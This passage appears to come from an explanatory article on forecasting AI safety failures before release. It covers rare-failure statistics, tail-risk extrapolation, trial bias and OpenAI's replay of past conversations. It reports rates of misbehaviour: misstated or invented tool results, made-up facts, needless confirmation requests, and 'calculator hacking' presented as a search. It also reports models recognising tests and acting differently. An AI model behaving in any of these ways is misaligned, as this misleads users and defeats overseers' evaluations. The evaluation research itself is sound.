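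Detecting a change in the rate of a rare failure takes even more data. A developer needs about 780,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 failures per 100,000 conversations, at the usual 5% significance level.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from a small test by estimating the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, instead of recording whether it did. Let q(n) be the probability of a harmful answer that only one request in n exceeds. They found that −ln q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold, so they can extrapolate q(n) to larger n.

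For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has a probability q of a harmful answer above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a q above one in 10,000. Then −ln q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds, when the number of requests grows tenfold. Two more tenfold increases, each with the same factor, bring it to 4.1. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 requests is therefore about a 1.7% chance of a harmful answer, even though the test may not have produced any.

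Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. But they fit the trend to only the ten riskiest requests, so a few unusual ones can change the forecast a lot. They also assume that test and live requests come from the same distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports accurate forecasts, from a random 30% of 7,725 harmful requests to the other 70%. The requests were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, so the two parts contained versions of the same questions. Both experiments address the problem of scale, but neither addresses distribution shift.

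### Why a small test group can mislead

A trial with millions of users can still produce misleading results if they are a small share of all users. Zheng and Zhao (2025) examine this problem at the games platform Roblox in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*. Most users in such a trial still have the old recommender, so it largely determines which items become popular, what creators make and what data the next model learns from.

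The effect a developer wants to know is the average result if everyone has the new system, minus the average result if everyone has the old one. The trial instead compares two groups who share a platform that the old system dominates. Subtracting the true effect from the measured one gives

bias = (new system in the trial − new system at full release) − (old system in the trial − old system at full release)

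Suppose users spend 10 minutes a day on the platform when everyone has the old recommender and 11 when everyone has the new one. In a trial that gives the new recommender to 1% of users, those users spend 10.1 minutes and the rest spend 10. The trial measures a gain of 0.1 minutes when the true gain is 1, a bias of −0.9. Running the trial for longer, or on a platform ten times as large, would make the estimate of 0.1 more precise but would not reduce the bias.

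Some effects of a full release may not appear in a small test. A multiplayer game needs enough players at the same time, and a 1% group may not supply them. New items may need a lot of exposure before they catch on. Creators have little reason to change their work for a ranking system that few people use.

Zheng and Zhao describe a redesign of the thumbnails for items in the feed, which Roblox launched in two phases for different groups of users. Trials before each launch found no significant effect, but later analyses found an improvement, possibly because creators had adapted their thumbnails to the new format. Some changes to the ranking algorithm also did better after launch than in trials. The evidence is weak because Zheng and Zhao give no effect sizes and other things may have changed between the trials and the later measurements.

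Trials are usually expected to favour the old system, but the formula also allows them to favour the new one. For example, a travel app may please 1% of its users by sending them to a quiet beach, but sending everyone there would make it crowded. Raising the new system's share to 50% is a partial check. If the measured effect changes as the share grows, the 1% result was a poor guide to full release. Training each version only on data from its own users is a more thorough remedy, but it can be too expensive for a large platform.

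### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has developed a way to forecast a chatbot's behaviour before any user receives it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

1. Choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
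2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of bad responses is the forecast.
5. After release, grade live responses in the same way and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were mostly forbidden content, such as hateful or sexual text, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

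OpenAI's usual tests use difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models responded badly to them. Williams and colleagues first compared how well replay and these difficult prompts predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in the next model. Among forbidden-content categories whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where they produced no failures in either model and so gave no prediction. Without those three cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7.

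The difficult prompts are also weak forecasts because they show how often a model fails in cases that were hard for earlier models, but not how often such cases arise. Replay uses an ordinary sample of conversations, so its failure rate can be compared directly with the rate in live use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 responses, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

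### Comparison with repeating the last rate

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Before examining the live results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that replay would be more accurate than this forecast. The results didn't support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). Replay scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. The table gives some examples, in cases per 100,000 responses.

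| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 live rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Replay would have scored better on average than the last rate if made-up facts were excluded, but its overall score would have been much worse if invented tool results were excluded.

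Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours using the previous model's rate as the forecast. Replay had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This suggests that replay is most useful when rates change more. But a developer can't sort behaviours this way before release, because the size of each change is part of what they are trying to forecast.

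The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also made only partly in advance. The team registered one set on March 6, 2026, before the release, and another on April 20, after improving the method. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until April 21, so the results could not have influenced either set. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

### Changed traffic and imperfect replay

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the live rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Chance can't explain the gap, because in 200,000 responses the forecast corresponds to about three cases and the live rate to about 70.

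A forecast can go wrong because users' conversations change after release or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues changed one thing at a time, as in the formula that splits a rise in error:

- They replayed GPT-5.4's own live conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the result with its live rate. The conversations and the model are the same, so any difference comes from imperfect replay.
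- They replayed conversations from GPT-5.2 and from GPT-5.4, using GPT-5.4 both times. The model and the replay system are the same, so any difference comes from changed conversations.

Imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay system, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The likely cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed responses and the software behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI says it has since fixed. Errors from imperfect replay can also cancel errors from changed conversations. If changed conversations double the live rate and imperfect replay doubles the forecast, the forecast will still match the live rate.

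Replay is harder when a model uses tools, because its actions may depend on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. It then gave a judge model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

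The rates being forecast change over time, so even a perfect replay could miss them. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's adjustments, such as changes to the system prompt. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. They had used a longer period, which covers more situations but includes older habits.

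### Replaying older public conversations

A company launching its first chatbot has no earlier conversations to replay, and outside researchers can't see OpenAI's. Both could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with three newer models. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show more of a given behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

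That is a useful result for conversations two or three years old, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours that mostly involve tools or long tasks as for the rest. A few very large errors probably account for much of that figure, since 95% of all the forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 or less. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so the data contain little of the tool use in which these failures arise.

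Outside researchers also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In Williams and colleagues' study, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deceptive behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Models that recognise tests

A test can also mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. This is a form of input shift, since the signs of a test are part of the input and are mostly absent in live use. A model may behave better when the input suggests that it is being graded, or more recklessly when the input suggests that the situation isn't real.

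Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those in each group of conventional tests. The conventional tests often had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Some live conversations looked like tests because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

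The advantage was smaller in a more recent replay of coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 tasks from the company's employees, using GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, although those sessions came from several models.

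Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model mentioned a test in its reasoning. Explicit suspicion of a test therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement. But a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning generally revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did.

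Apollo Research, an outside group, tested Astra for deception and sabotage in artificial scenarios. Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

### What replay leaves out

Replay forecasts how a new model would respond to the people who already use the product. In the earlier example where novices' share of advice requests rises from 40% to 90%, replay would forecast an error of 20% on advice instead of the true 30%. A developer who expected this rise could give novices' conversations more weight, but no weighting can represent a type of user missing from the existing conversations.

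New features raise the same problem. When a model can make purchases for the first time, old conversations contain no requests for it to buy something. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that replay would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. The models they studied followed one another within a few months and handled broadly similar conversations.

Replay also stops after one response. The earlier answers in each conversation come from the old model, so the new model starts from a point it might never have reached itself, and the user never reacts to what it writes. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Those experiments don't show what happens over weeks, as users learn what a new model can do and begin to trust it with harder tasks.

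The graders apply the same standard before and after release, which makes the forecasts easy to check. But neither the forecast nor the live rate would reflect a change in users' own standards. The two can match even if users grow less satisfied or the grader consistently makes the same mistake. Replay also tests only the model. In its safety report for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says it expects fewer violations in the real product than in its replay estimates because other safeguards stop some bad responses.

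Replay can also miss rare failures, just as a small trial can. OpenAI doesn't expect its current method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 9.5% chance of appearing in a replay of a million, the same chance that a 1-in-10,000 failure has of appearing in a trial of 1,000. Jones and colleagues note that deployed language models process billions of requests a day, and at that volume such a failure would happen hundreds of times daily. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often than ordinary ones and using weights to correct for the oversampling. This would make rare failures easier to find in existing kinds of conversation, but it wouldn't reveal failures that only a new feature can trigger.
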